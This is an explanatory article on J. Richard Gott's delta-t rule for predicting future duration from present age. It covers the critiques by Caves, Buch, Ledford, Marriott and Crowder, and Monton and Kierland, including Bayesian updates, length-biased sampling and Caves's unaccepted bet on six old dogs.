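# Ledford, Marriott and Crowder's 2001 critique of Gott's lifetime-prediction rule

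## Gott's rule for predicting how long things will last

*Lifetime prediction from only present age*, a three-page article by Anthony Ledford, Paul Marriott and Martin Crowder in *Physics Letters A* (2001), examines a method for predicting how much longer a thing will last from only how long it has lasted so far. The method comes from J. Richard Gott, an astrophysicist at Princeton University. In their abstract, Ledford and his coauthors call the method widely used and say they are writing because "confusion still reigns" over whether it has any justification.

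Gott published the rule in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (*Nature*, 1993). It uses a thing's present age, t_p, to give probabilities for its future duration, t_f. The thing's future has a 50 per cent chance of being at least as long as its past, a 10 per cent chance of being at least nine times as long, and a 95 per cent chance of being between 1/39 and 39 times as long. These multiples are the same for everything. Gott has applied them to Stonehenge, the Soviet Union, Christianity, Microsoft, *Nature* and the human species.

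The rule soon reached a general audience. In July 1999 *The New Yorker* published "How to Predict Everything", an article on the rule by the science writer Timothy Ferris. James Glanz (2000) wrote in his *New York Times* article *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* that Gott had given "the delta-t lecture" to him and many other science journalists.

### The delta-t argument

Gott starts from the astronomers' principle that our place in the universe is unlikely to be special. Copernicus argued that the Earth was not at the centre of the universe, and later astronomers learned to distrust any theory that put us there. When Edwin Hubble saw about equal numbers of galaxies receding in every direction, our own galaxy looked like the centre of a great explosion, but astronomers concluded that observers in every galaxy would have the same view. Gott (1997), in *A grim reckoning*,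 an article for *New Scientist*, explains that an observer is more likely to be in an ordinary place than a special one because there are many ordinary places and few special ones.

Gott then applies the same reasoning to time. Someone who comes across a thing at no particular moment in its life is probably not seeing its first days or its last. The premise is that the moment of observation is not special within the thing's life, and it is known as the temporal Copernican principle. Gott calls his argument from this premise the delta-t argument, after the usual symbol in physics for a length of time. "Life" here means the period in which anyone could observe the thing, which ends when the thing stops existing or when no observers remain, whichever comes first.

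The derivation needs only school algebra. Write T for the total duration, so that T = t_p + t_f. The fraction t_p/T is 0 at the beginning of the thing's life and 1 at the end. If the moment of observation is not special, Gott reasons, this fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Statisticians call that a uniform distribution, and under it the chance of landing in any stretch equals the length of the stretch. The stretch from 0.025 to 0.975 has length 0.95. Since 0.025 is 1/40 and 0.975 is 39/40, it follows that with probability 0.95

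1/40 < t_p / (t_p + t_f) < 39/40

Turn each term upside down, which reverses the order of the inequality:

40/39 < (t_p + t_f) / t_p < 40

The middle term is the same as 1 + t_f/t_p, so subtracting 1 throughout leaves

1/39 < t_f / t_p < 39

and multiplying by t_p gives the 95 per cent interval for the future duration. The odd-looking 39 has no deeper origin. A thing caught one-fortieth of the way through its life has one part behind it and thirty-nine ahead.

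A 50 per cent interval uses the middle half of the life instead. The fraction t_p/T lies between 1/4 and 3/4 with probability 0.5. Its reciprocal, 1 + t_f/t_p, then lies between 4/3 and 4, so the future duration is between 1/3 and 3 times the present age. Gott preferred 95 per cent in print because scientists customarily expect that much confidence, but the 95 per cent interval is much wider, with a top 1,521 times its bottom.

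A more general form covers all such intervals at once. Pick any positive number Y and ask how likely the thing is to last at least Y times its present age into the future. That happens exactly when the total duration is at least (1 + Y) times t_p, which is to say when the fraction t_p/T is no greater than 1/(1 + Y). Under a uniform distribution the chance of that is 1/(1 + Y) itself:

probability that t_f ≥ Y × t_p  =  1/(1 + Y)

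Setting Y to 1 gives a probability of one-half. The formula also gives the 95 per cent interval. The chance of lasting at least another 1/39 of the present age is 39/40, and the chance of lasting at least another 39 times the present age is 1/40, so the chance of falling between the two is 38/40, or 0.95. If a single best guess is needed, it is that the future will be about as long as the past. Bostrom (2002), in *The Doomsday Argument*, points out that on Gott's assumption this guess will be too high half the time and too low half the time.

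### The Berlin Wall

Gott had the idea in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall on a summer holiday between graduating from Harvard and starting at Princeton. The Wall was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of relations between East and West and had not come to see the Wall go up or come down, so he assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in its existence. That gave a 50 per cent chance that he was seeing it in the middle two quarters of its life. He told a friend that, with that probability, the Wall would stand for at least another two and two-thirds years but less than another 24.

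| Future duration of at least | Probability under Gott's rule | For the Wall in 1969 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/39 of present age | 97.5% | about 75 days |
| 1/3 of present age | 75% | 2 years 8 months |
| present age | 50% | 8 years |
| 3 times present age | 25% | 24 years |
| 39 times present age | 2.5% | 312 years |

The Wall came down in November 1989, about twenty years after Gott's visit. It had stood for about 28 years, and he saw it about two-sevenths of the way through that time, just inside the middle half.

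Gott says this success led him to work out the logic, but it is weak evidence for the rule. A forecast with even odds came true once, and its range ran from the early 1970s to 1993. Someone with no theory who guessed "a few years at least, but not another generation" would have done as well. The calculation uses the wall's age and nothing about the Cold War, so the forecast would have been the same for an eight-year-old wall anywhere else.

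### Prior, posterior and conditional probability

Most of the dispute over the rule depends on a few terms from probability theory. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given another, and the order matters. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, explain the arithmetic of nested groups using people born in Sydney and people born in Australia. Given that someone was born in Sydney, the chance that they were born in Australia is 1, but given that someone was born in Australia, the chance that they were born in Sydney is much lower. Calculating one chance from the other requires knowing how many people were born in each place.

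The prior is the set of probabilities that a person gives to competing hypotheses before seeing some piece of evidence. The posterior is the set they should give afterwards. By Bayes's theorem, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is its prior probability times its likelihood (the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true), rescaled so that the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

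*Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott 2007) gives an example adapted from the philosopher John Leslie. One urn holds balls numbered 1 to 10 and another holds balls numbered 1 to 1,000. You pick an urn at random, so each has a prior probability of 1/2, and you draw ball number 7 from it. The chance of drawing a 7 is 1/10 from the small urn and 1/1,000 from the large one. Multiplying by the priors gives 1/20 and 1/2,000, a ratio of 100 to 1. The posterior probability that you picked the small urn is therefore 100/101, or about 99 per cent.

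A different prior can reverse the conclusion, even with the same ball. Suppose you had picked your urn from a cellar containing a thousand large urns and one small one. The 7 still favours the small urn by a factor of 100, but the odds against that urn were 1,000 to 1 before the draw, so they are still 10 to 1 after it. You are probably holding a large urn. Only a ball numbered 11 or higher would settle the question whatever the prior, since the small urn contains no such ball.

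With lifetimes, the hypotheses are the possible total durations T, and the evidence is the present age. The prior, w(T), is the probability someone gives each total duration before learning the age. Finding a wall that is eight years old rules out every total duration shorter than eight years, just as ball 11 rules out the small urn. How the probabilities of the longer durations change depends on the prior and on how the observer came to be looking at the wall.

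The algebra of the delta-t argument uses no prior. It starts with the probability that the present age falls in some part of the total duration, given that duration, but a forecaster wants the probability of each total duration given the present age. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, argues that nothing in probability theory justifies getting the second from the first in this way. He credits the objection to P. Buch, who raised it in a letter to *Nature*. Gott replied to Buch with a prior that leads to the same numbers.

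### Where Gott would not use the rule

Gott warns a wedding guest not to apply the formula to the marriage. One minute after the vows, the formula would give the couple a 97.5 per cent chance of parting within 39 minutes. Gott says the guest is there to see the marriage begin, so the moment of observation is not random.

The philosophers Bradley Monton and Brian Kierland (2006), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, attribute the problem to a selection effect, a bias that comes from how the observer arrived at the observation. They imagine a park where geysers erupt either for an hour or for years, and visitors do not know which. A tour bus brings the visitors to watch a geyser start erupting and leaves after a few minutes. The visitors learn nothing about how long eruptions last, because they would have seen those first minutes in either case. If the bus had instead happened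 to pass a geyser that had been erupting for only a few minutes, that would have been some evidence that eruptions are short. Arriving by chance is not enough to justify the marriage forecast, though, because a stranger who comes across a couple one minute into their marriage still knows far too much about marriages to give them even odds of splitting up in the next minute.

Gott also excludes the universe as a whole. Intelligent observers appeared only long after the Big Bang, so their observations cannot be spread evenly over the universe's whole life.

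Radioactive atoms pose another difficulty for the rule, because an atom's chance of decaying in the next minute is the same however long it has existed. Once the decay rate is known, the atom's age carries no information about its future. Caves gives the example of an excited atom, which decays by the same law, with an average life of 20 minutes. If someone finds it still excited after 15 minutes, Gott's rule gives it one chance in five of lasting at least another hour, while the decay law gives e⁻³, or about one in twenty. If someone finds it still excited after an hour, the rule's figure rises to one-half, but the true chance is still about one in twenty. Gott accepted this point when Buch raised it. According to Monton and Kierland, he replied that a known rate of decay fixes the odds on the future "independently of the particular observed value" of the past.

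Gott makes the same concession for cases where there are records of similar things. When *Nature* published his paper on May 27, 1993, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. The rule predicted, with 95 per cent confidence, that he would stay in office for between 3 and 4,953 more days. From the terms of earlier presidents, Gott worked out a narrower range of 72 to 4,295 days. Adding the constitutional rules and the chances of death, resignation and re-election narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left office 2,795 days after the paper appeared. Gott compares the rule to a coarse telescope that correctly places a source inside a large box, even if a better telescope later places it inside a smaller one. But the rule's upper limit was more than thirteen further years in office, which the two-term limit forbids, so anyone who knew about that limit had no reason to take the upper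 part of the range seriously.

Commentators disagree about how firmly Gott holds to these limits. Caves read him as offering a universal rule, to be used whatever else one knows. Monton and Kierland call that reading uncharitable, citing the atom and Gott's remark that actual data on other intelligent species would take precedence over his forecast for ours. Caves was not persuaded. In a second paper with the same main title, *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he remarked that the cautions "don't cramp his style much" and listed some two dozen things to which Gott had applied the rule.

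The examples support Caves. At age 46.3, Gott used the rule to predict that he would live between 1.2 and 1,806 more years, although he says in the *New Scientist* article that statistics on human lifespans predict a person's lifespan better. In the same article he warns against using the formula at weddings but invites readers to try it on their current relationship, because the magazine's arrival has no special connection with the relationship's history. That reason addresses the timing of the observation but not what people already know about how long relationships last. Bostrom complains that Gott never discusses in detail when the argument applies in practice, and beyond these few exceptions readers have to work that out themselves.

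## The 2001 paper, and why average accuracy is not a prediction for one case

Ledford et al. examined whether Gott's rule has a sound basis at all, which his cautions leave open. In their abstract, they promise "a focused and precise examination" of the method but don't give the result. They published the article in March 2001, a little over a year after Caves's first critique. They cite that critique, though Caves later counted their article among five papers that had missed his point.

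Other works cite the article for particular steps in the argument. In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom lists it under "see also" in a footnote about two objections to Gott. One is that Gott ignores what people already know about how long a thing is likely to last. The other is that finding that a thing exists is some evidence that it lasts a long time. Bostrom published both in 1997, and Caves reached them independently.

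The cognitive scientists Griffiths and Tenenbaum cite the article three times in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition* (2006). They asked 350 undergraduates to predict totals from partial figures, such as a man's life span from his age or a film's final takings from its takings so far. They compared the answers with a calculation that assumes we are equally likely to come across a man at any moment of his life, and they cite the article for that assumption. They also cite it for the general problem of estimating a total from one observation, and in a list of models that treat every kind of thing alike. The students' answers did not fit such models. A good guess for a film's total is about one and a half times its takings so far. The same multiple would have a ten-year-old girl die at 15 and her 75-year-old grandfather at 112, and the students did not predict life spans that way.

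None of these works reports what Ledford and his coauthors concluded. Caves discusses most fully whether a method that is right in 95 per cent of cases has a 95 per cent chance of being right about a thing whose age you have just learned.

### Right for 95 per cent of everything

In statistics, a method's coverage is the share of cases in which its intervals contain the true value. Gott's 95 per cent interval has the coverage he claims. If many things that last 10 years in total are each observed at a random moment, the interval is wrong only for those observed in their first or last three months, which are 5 per cent of the cases. For things that last 1,000 years, it is wrong only in the first or last 25 years, which is again 5 per cent. The failure rate is the same for every total duration, so the mix of durations makes no difference. Caves proves this in his 2000 paper and accepts that,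 for things of unknown age, Gott's rule follows from the temporal Copernican principle.

The proof sorts things by total duration. A forecaster cannot sort them that way, because the total duration is what she wants to find out. She knows the age, so she needs to know how often the rule is right among things of that age.

In his 2008 paper, Caves illustrates the difference with a graph that plots each thing in progress as a point, with present age on the horizontal axis and future duration on the vertical axis. Things with the same total duration lie along a diagonal line, because their past and future add up to the same number. Random observation spreads the points evenly along every diagonal, so half the points on each have more future than past. Things with the same age lie on a vertical line, and random observation does not spread them evenly there, because their heights depend on how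 common each total duration is. Gott derives his rule from the even spread along the diagonals, but he uses it to forecast how long something of a known age will last, which depends on the spread along a vertical line.

Caves illustrates this by returning to the Berlin Wall. A tourist who didn't know when the Wall was built could reasonably give even odds that he was seeing it in the middle half of its life, but he couldn't convert this into a number of years without an age to multiply. Gott knew that the Wall dated from 1961, so he could calculate a number. But knowing the age also meant that he had to consider only eight-year-old walls, and the even odds were based on walls of every age.

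### If everything lasted exactly 100 years

An artificial case shows how large the gap can be. Suppose everything lasts exactly 100 years. The 95 per cent interval then fails for anything younger than 2.5 years, because its remaining life is more than 39 times its present age. It also fails for anything older than 97.5 years, because its remaining life is less than 1/39 of its present age. It succeeds at every age in between, so someone who applies it to things met at random will be right 95 per cent of the time.

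If everything lasts exactly 100 years, something one year old has 99 years left. The rule's 95 per cent interval for its future runs from about nine days to 39 years, so the interval is wrong for everything of that age. At age 50 the interval runs from 1.3 to 1,950 years and is always right. At any given age, the chance that the interval is right is either 0 or 1, and 95 per cent is the average over all ages.

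Caves gives a grimmer version. A captive wakes up drugged in a small room where a timer is running, and knows that poison gas will fill the room once the timer has run for 30 minutes. While unable to see the dial, the captive can reasonably give even odds that more than 15 minutes remain. Then the captive sees that the timer has been running for 20 minutes, which leaves ten. Gott's rule still gives a two in three chance of living longer than another ten minutes, and its 95 per cent interval for the remaining time extends to 13 hours.

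Gott could fairly answer that nobody would use the rule after learning the total duration, just as he would not use it on an atom with a known decay rate. But for someone who had never heard of the hundred-year law, the rule's average accuracy would still not show how accurate it is at a particular age. That person could quote 95 per cent for every object, be right exactly 95 per cent of the time across all ages, and still be wrong about every one-year-old object.

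### If things lasted 10 years on average

Most things do not have a fixed lifetime. The opposite extreme is a risk of ending that is the same at every age, as it is for the atoms in Caves's earlier example. Lifetimes then follow an exponential distribution. If they average 10 years, the chance of lasting another a years is e^(−a/10), whatever the present age, so a thing now aged a has that chance of reaching age 2a. Gott's rule puts the chance of reaching twice the present age at one-half for everything.

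| Present age | Chance of reaching twice that age (rule: 0.5) | Chance that the 95% interval is right (rule: 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 years | 0.990 | 0.323 |
| 1 year | 0.905 | 0.977 |
| 10 years | 0.368 | 0.975 |
| 30 years | 0.050 | 0.926 |
| All ages, met at random | 0.500 | 0.950 |

The averages in the bottom row agree with the rule because young things are more common than old ones. If things keep starting at a steady rate, the share that have reached age a is also e^(−a/10). Weighting the chance of doubling at each age by how often an observer meets that age gives

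∫₀^∞ (1/10) e^(−a/10) × e^(−a/10) da = 1/2

The chance that something will reach twice its present age averages one-half, but it varies widely with age. Half the things an observer meets are younger than 6.9 years, and three-quarters of those will reach twice their present age, compared with one-quarter of the older half. The rule's figure of one-half is correct only at 6.9 years. It is too low for younger things and too high for older ones.

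The 95 per cent interval, in the right-hand column, does badly on very young things, since an upper limit of 3.9 years is too short for about two-thirds of the things that are five weeks old. At most other ages the interval is so wide that it is right close to 95 per cent of the time, as Gott says, even where the rule's even-odds forecast is badly wrong. A test of the rule as a predictor should therefore use the even-odds forecast, but Gott has mostly reported results for the 95 per cent interval.

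### Forty-four shows and 313 leaders

On 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published his article, Gott looked up the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows listed in *The New Yorker* and called each theatre to find out when its show had opened. Ferris reported in *How to Predict Everything* (1999) that by July 1999, 36 of them had closed, all within their 95 per cent intervals, and the other eight were still within theirs, a record Gott described as "batting a thousand".

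The rule predicts about two failures in 44, so finding none is unremarkable. The test is also hard to fail. A show that had been running for a year would fail only if it closed within nine days or ran for another 39 years. *Cats* had been running for 3,885 days, which gave it an interval from 100 days to 415 years. Caves points out that *Cats* was still running on 30 November 1999, when the rule gave it one chance in five of running for at least another 68.6 years and one in twenty of running for another 326. He thought such figures left out obvious facts about the theatre, such as changes in taste and the turnover of nearly everyone involved in a production.

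Applying the rule to shows one at a time also produces inconsistent forecasts. Brian (2007) makes this objection in *Against the Copernicans*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, using two plays of different ages. Suppose, for illustration, that one show opened 10 weeks ago and another opened 100 weeks ago. The rule gives the newer show an even chance of running for another 10 weeks. The period in which both shows have been running also began 10 weeks ago, so the rule gives that period an even chance of lasting another 10 weeks too. Both forecasts can be right only if the older show is certain to be running in 10 weeks whenever the newer one is. The same reasoning applies to any length of time, so the rule implies that the older show will not close first, which nobody can know from the two opening dates alone.

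The two figures are compatible as averages. Half of all shows observed at a random moment will double their age, and so will half of all overlaps between shows. The figures conflict when someone who knows the two opening dates treats both averages as forecasts for this pair.

Two days later, on the same blog, John Q (2007) pointed out in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* that statisticians and social scientists had been working on such problems for some time. Their field is survival analysis, which labour economists use to estimate how long spells of unemployment last. In its terms, the shows running on a given day are a sample of incomplete durations. A survival analyst would collect the opening and closing dates of many shows and estimate the risk of closing at each age, whereas Gott's test combines all the ages into one success rate.

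Gott's larger test has the same limitation. In his 2007 paper on human spaceflight, Gott reports on the 313 world leaders in power on 27 May 1993. Excluding one undecided case, and assuming that nobody still in office would serve past the age of 100, the 95 per cent formula had succeeded in 94.55 per cent of cases. That is 295 successes and 17 failures, compared with about 16 failures expected under the rule.

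This is close agreement, and mathematics did not guarantee it, because the proof of coverage assumes a random moment and Gott used one calendar date. If a wave of revolutions had just put dozens of new people in power, an unusual number of leaders would have been in the first fortieth of their time in office, and the formula would have failed more often. The result is decent evidence that 27 May 1993 was a typical date for the world's governments.

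The formula's average accuracy is not evidence that a leader who has served for 20 years has an even chance of serving another 20. To test that, someone would have to group the leaders by time already served and count how many in each group went on to serve at least as long again. If 313 things had the exponential lifetimes in the table, the formula would be correct for about 95 per cent of them on average, but the even-odds forecast would be wrong at almost every age.

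*Nature* is another of Gott's examples. It was 123 years old in 1993, so the rule gave it a 95 per cent chance of continuing for between 3.15 and 4,800 more years. Caves remarks that anyone could have written down a very wide interval and had the same success. He assumes instead that an established periodical faces a constant one-in-60 risk of closing each year. *Nature* then has a 12.9 per cent chance of lasting another 123 years and a less than 0.03 per cent chance of lasting another 492, compared with 50 and 20 per cent under Gott's rule. Gott's 95 per cent interval would still have a 94.9 per cent chance of being right, so *Nature*'s survival past the lower limit is almost no evidence for one account over the other.

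A baseball forecast has the same weakness. In 1996 Gott said with 95 per cent confidence that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would win it again between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, which was inside the interval, but under his rule they had only a 10 per cent chance of winning by then. Caves puts that chance at 26 per cent by assuming that each of the 30 major-league clubs is equally likely to win every year.

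### The bet on six old dogs

Caves thought the best way to find out whether someone believes a probability is to offer a bet on it. Bets on human lifetimes would have taken too long to settle, so he chose dogs. In October and December 1999 he emailed the faculty, staff and graduate students of his department to ask about their pets. He learned of 24 dogs and put a notarized list of their names, breeds, birth dates and caretakers in his personnel file.

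Six of the dogs were more than ten years old. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of them that it would not live to twice the age it had reached on 3 December 1999. He offered odds of 2:1 in Gott's favour, so Gott would win $2,000 for each dog that reached that age and lose $1,000 for each that did not. Gott's rule gives every dog an even chance of doubling its age, so by that rule each bet was worth $500 to him on average, or $3,000 for all six. (Caves's first paper gave this total as $6,000, and his second gave the correct figure.) Gott would lose money overall only if he lost at least five of the six bets, which had a probability of 7/64, or about 11 per cent.

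Gott turned down the bet. Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000) quotes him as saying "I don't do bets". He also argued that the bet was biased, because his rule works for a dog picked at random from the list. He expected the 95 per cent formula to be right for roughly 95 per cent of the 24 dogs once they had all died. Caves replied that by refusing, Gott had conceded the paper's main point, that the rule is not universal.

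Gott was right that Caves had not chosen the dogs at random. He was probably right about the 24 dogs too, but he could be right about them and still lose every bet. For a ten-year-old dog, the 95 per cent interval for its remaining life runs from about three months to 390 years. If the dog dies at 13, its remaining life was within the interval, but an even-odds bet that it would live to 20 loses.

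The complaint about bias is harder to reconcile with how Gott uses the rule elsewhere. He had published forecasts of how long *Nature*, *Cats* and he himself would last, and he did not pick any of these at random without looking at their ages. Caves selected six dogs by their ages, but a forecaster who learns a dog's age is in the same position, because only dogs of that age are then relevant. If the rule gives a 12-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24, it does so regardless of how Caves chose the dog.

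Caves compares this with a fan at a baseball game who announces that half the crowd are in the first half of their lives, then tells the parents of a one-month-old that their baby has a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before tomorrow's game. The first statement is roughly true of the crowd, but it does not support the second.

In May and June 2008 Caves contacted the caretakers and confirmed that all six dogs had died. None could have doubled its age before December 2009, so he would have won every bet and collected $6,000. Under Gott's rule, the chance of winning all six was one in 64. The result was unsurprising, because people know roughly how long dogs live, and Caves had used that knowledge to choose his side of the bet. He noted that betting on the youngest dogs on the list to survive was also a good bet against the rule. For an animal whose usual life span nobody knew, he could not have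 chosen a side from the birth dates alone.

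## What must be assumed before an age can predict a lifetime

Caves used his knowledge of dogs as a prior, w(T). Papers on Gott's rule use two methods to combine a prior with a present age, and the two methods give different answers from the same prior.

### Two ways to update on an age

Buch set out one of them in his 1994 letter to *Nature*, and Gott adopted it in his reply. If the moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in a life of length T, every age between 0 and T has the same probability density, 1/T. A long total duration therefore makes any particular age less likely, just as the large urn made ball 7 less likely. Bayes's theorem multiplies the prior by this 1/T and removes every duration shorter than the present age. Apart from rescaling, the result is

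posterior = w(T) × 1/T, for T ≥ t_p

Caves calls this derivation "dead wrong". A park full of geysers illustrates his objection. Suppose that every minute, one one-hour eruption and one ten-hour eruption begin somewhere in the park. A visitor picks an erupting geyser at random and learns that it started 30 minutes ago. Because the two kinds begin equally often, Buch's update gives odds of 10 to 1 that this eruption is a short one, or about 91 per cent. But equal numbers of short and long eruptions began 30 minutes ago, and all of them are still going, so the correct figure is 50 per cent.

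Buch's update leaves out the fact that the geyser was erupting, which the visitor knew before seeing the clock. At any moment the park has 60 short eruptions in progress and 600 long ones, so a random visitor is ten times as likely to come across a long one. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. The age of 30 minutes then favours a short eruption by 10 to 1, and the two factors cancel.

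Caves derives the general result in the same two steps. Let the thing be equally likely to start at any time within some very long period Δ. The chance that a single look finds it in progress is T/Δ, so finding it in progress multiplies the prior by T. Learning its age then multiplies by 1/T:

posterior = w(T) × T × 1/T = w(T), for T ≥ t_p

The posterior is the prior with durations shorter than the age removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Someone who had watched the thing from its first day would reach the same posterior without using the Copernican principle. According to Caves, Buch combined a factor of 1/T that holds only for things in progress with a prior for all things, whether in progress or not.

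The choice of update makes a large difference. Take again the exponential lifetimes with a mean of 10 years. At age 10, Caves's update gives the same 0.368 chance of reaching 20 as before. Buch's update divides the prior by T before comparing the same two ranges:

∫₂₀^∞ (e^(−T/10)/T) dT ÷ ∫₁₀^∞ (e^(−T/10)/T) dT = 0.0489/0.2194 = 0.223

| Present age | Chance of doubling it, Caves's update | Chance of doubling it, Buch's update |
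|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.905 | 0.671 |
| 10 years | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 30 years | 0.050 | 0.028 |

If the things really do face a constant risk and last 10 years on average, Caves's column is correct at every age.

### Whether the observer could have come too early or too late

Buch's update would be right if the park assigned one visitor to each eruption, short or long, and brought that visitor at a random moment during it, so that nobody arrived at a quiet geyser. Short and long eruptions would then get equal numbers of visitors, but a visitor to a one-hour eruption would be ten times as likely as a visitor to a long one to arrive around the half-hour mark. Someone who arrived at that point should put the chance of a short eruption at 10/11.

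In *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom says Gott's method works only if you were bound to observe the thing during its life, however long it lasted. He calls this the "no-outsider" requirement. If you could have looked before the thing began or after it ended, finding it in progress is some evidence that it lasts a long time. Gott's trip to Berlin does not meet the requirement, because a student touring Europe in 1960 would have found no wall there, and one touring in 1995 would have found it gone. The human species is a harder case, since no human could have looked before it began.

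Monton and Kierland reply that the factor T does not defeat Gott, because w(T) can describe a forecaster's opinion about things now in progress instead of all things that ever exist. The length bias is then already in the prior, and multiplying by T would count it twice. They are right. In the exponential example, the things in progress at any moment have total durations averaging 20 years, not 10, and Buch's update applied to that distribution gives 0.368 at age 10, the same as Caves's. Each update is correct for its own prior, and the mistake is to base the prior on everything that ever started and then use the update meant for things in progress.

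Ledford, Marriott and Crowder add that evidence can undermine either factor, T or 1/T. If everything in a class exists now, long-lived members are no more likely to be found than short-lived ones. If things tend to be found at a particular stage of their lives, the factor 1/T is wrong. They concede that the cases in which the factor T disappears are "somewhat far-fetched".

*On Optimality and Human Prediction of Event Duration in Real-Time, Real-World Contexts* (2025) gives a more ordinary case. Pat, a passenger who knows the route, has to predict the total length of a train trip once a minute from departure. Pat must make a prediction at 20 minutes regardless of whether the trip will take 30 minutes or 60, so neither factor applies. Pat should just ignore remembered trips shorter than 20 minutes and average the rest. As the ride goes on, this average can only stay level or rise. The paper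 describes a paradox if Pat keeps giving the same answer as the elapsed time approaches it, because Pat's prior would then have to be shrinking during the trip.

The same disagreement continues over numbers of people. Suppose you are the k-th human ever born and want to estimate N, the number who will ever live. The statistician Radford Neal argued in 2006 that your rank only rules out totals smaller than k, which corresponds to Caves's treatment of durations. Brewer and colleagues also multiply by 1/N, as Buch did with time, because they treat the reasoner as randomly selected from all N people. Neal's method has no such step.

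### Caves's complaint about his readers

Caves wrote in 2008 that his argument had "not been appreciated and understood" in five papers: the 2001 article by Ledford, Marriott and Crowder, and later ones by Ken Olum, Elliott Sober, L. Bass, and Monton and Kierland. He did not say what any of them had got wrong, but explained his argument again with graphs.

The complaint does not fit Olum well. According to Monton and Kierland, Olum used the same factor T and concluded that a past lifetime shows only that the total is at least as long. Monton and Kierland state the factor correctly and dispute when it applies. But they go too far in saying that, on Caves's view, the present age gives no information about future duration. Caves's update rules out total durations shorter than the present age, which can change a forecast a great deal.

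Suppose that half of all walls are flimsy and last one year on average, while the other half are sturdy and last 100 years on average. Each kind faces a constant risk of collapse. A new wall of unknown kind has a 48 per cent chance of lasting five years. After five years nearly all the flimsy walls have collapsed, so a wall still standing has a 94 per cent chance of lasting another five. This result follows from Caves's update, which doesn't require the observer to have arrived at a random moment.

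Monton and Kierland use the term "Gott-like shift" for any case in which a greater age leads to a longer predicted future. They suspect that some of Gott's own examples are appealing because of this kind of reasoning. For instance, Gott advises travellers to choose a ship that has already completed many voyages, and whatever has kept such a ship afloat will probably continue to do so. A greater age can also lead to a shorter predicted future, as it does for people past infancy.

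### The prior behind Gott's rule

Gott's rule corresponds to one particular posterior, t_p/T² for durations longer than the present age. Adding up its probability beyond (1 + Y) times the age gives back the formula:

∫ from (1+Y)t_p to ∞ of (t_p/T²) dT = 1/(1 + Y)

Buch's update multiplies a prior of 1/T by 1/T to give this posterior of 1/T². Caves's update doesn't change the prior's shape, so the prior must already be 1/T². The two priors describe the same opinion, because if the lifetimes of all things follow 1/T², length bias multiplies that by T for things in progress, giving 1/T.

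Caves also expresses this prior as a risk of ending. At age T the risk is 1/T per unit of time, so something 10 years old faces a risk of about 10 per cent a year, and something 100 years old about 1 per cent. Anyone who forecasts with Gott's rule must believe that the risk falls in exactly this way.

The best argument for such a belief comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who asked in 1968 which prior suits someone with no idea of a quantity's scale. They have no reason to treat minutes differently from years, so changing the units should not change the form of the prior. Only a prior proportional to 1/T has this property. It gives the range from 1 to 10 years the same weight as the range from 10 to 100, and so on without end. It is called the Jeffreys prior because Harold Jeffreys had recommended it earlier.

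Monton and Kierland apply the argument to a visitor who knows nothing about geysers. The visitor reads a stopwatch timing a geyser's eruption, makes a forecast in minutes, and then notices that the stopwatch counts years. If the visitor has no idea how long geysers erupt, it is reasonable to keep the numbers and change minutes to years. Monton and Kierland think this is a better defence than Gott's own. Gott argued that any intelligent observer could adopt the prior and that the results would agree with the Copernican principle, but this argument is circular for anyone who doubts the principle.

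Caves accepts Jaynes's reasoning but applies the change of scale to the past and future together, for a thing known to be in progress. This yields 1/T² for all things, which leads to Gott's rule. Monton and Kierland also think it reasonable to apply the invariance to things in progress, so the two sides agree on the substance.

The rule is also consistent from one moment to the next. It gives an eruption that has lasted 10 minutes a one in two chance of reaching 20 minutes and a one in four chance of reaching 40. If the eruption does reach 20 minutes, its chance of reaching 40 therefore rises to one in two. The rule gives the same chance to someone who first sees the geyser at 20 minutes.

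### Objections to a prior with no time scale

Buch objected that the probabilities in a prior of 1/T cannot add up to 1, because their total is infinite. Gott answered that the posterior can be normalised even if the prior cannot, and Caves agreed. Monton and Kierland also agree, although they note that some philosophers of probability reject such priors.

In practice people usually have some upper limit in mind, which removes the infinity at the long end. Monton and Kierland suggest the lifetime of the Sun as a limit for anything on Earth. With such a limit, the forecast departs further from Gott's rule as the thing's age approaches the limit. Suppose that nothing of a certain kind can last more than 100 years, and that durations below this follow the 1/T prior. Buch's update then gives a one-year-old thing a 49.5 per cent chance of doubling its age, a 25-year-old thing a one in three chance,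 and a 50-year-old thing no chance.

A more damaging objection is that most things have time scales we already know about. Caves mentions the 30 years of a human generation, over which the people who run an institution and the people loyal to it change. He also shows how a forecaster can take account of both a time scale and a long record of survival. He sets the risk of ending at age T to

(1/T) × (T/τ)^β

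where τ is the time scale and β determines how much it matters. If β is 0 this is Gott's rule, and if β is 1 the risk is constant. With a time scale of 60 years and β at one-half, *Nature* had a 30.5 per cent chance in 1993 of publishing for another 123 years, compared with 50 per cent under Gott's rule and 12.9 per cent under constant risk. Its chance of another 1,107 years was 0.2 per cent, compared with Gott's 10 per cent. Caves attaches no importance to the particular numbers, and nothing in the example shows that one-half is the right value for β. It does show how much of Gott's forecast depends on leaving the 60 years out.

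This narrows the dispute over whether Caves read Gott uncharitably. At the end of his 2008 paper, Caves calls the rule "your best bet" when you can't identify any time scales. Monton and Kierland call Jaynes's argument "a beautiful result" that does not typically apply in practice. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what Gott meant.

### Lifetimes that follow other power laws

The prior 1/T² is a power law, meaning a prior of the form 1/T^α. If a thing's lifetime follows a power law with exponent α, then under Caves's update it has a chance of 2^(1−α) of reaching twice its present age. This chance is one-half only when α is 2.

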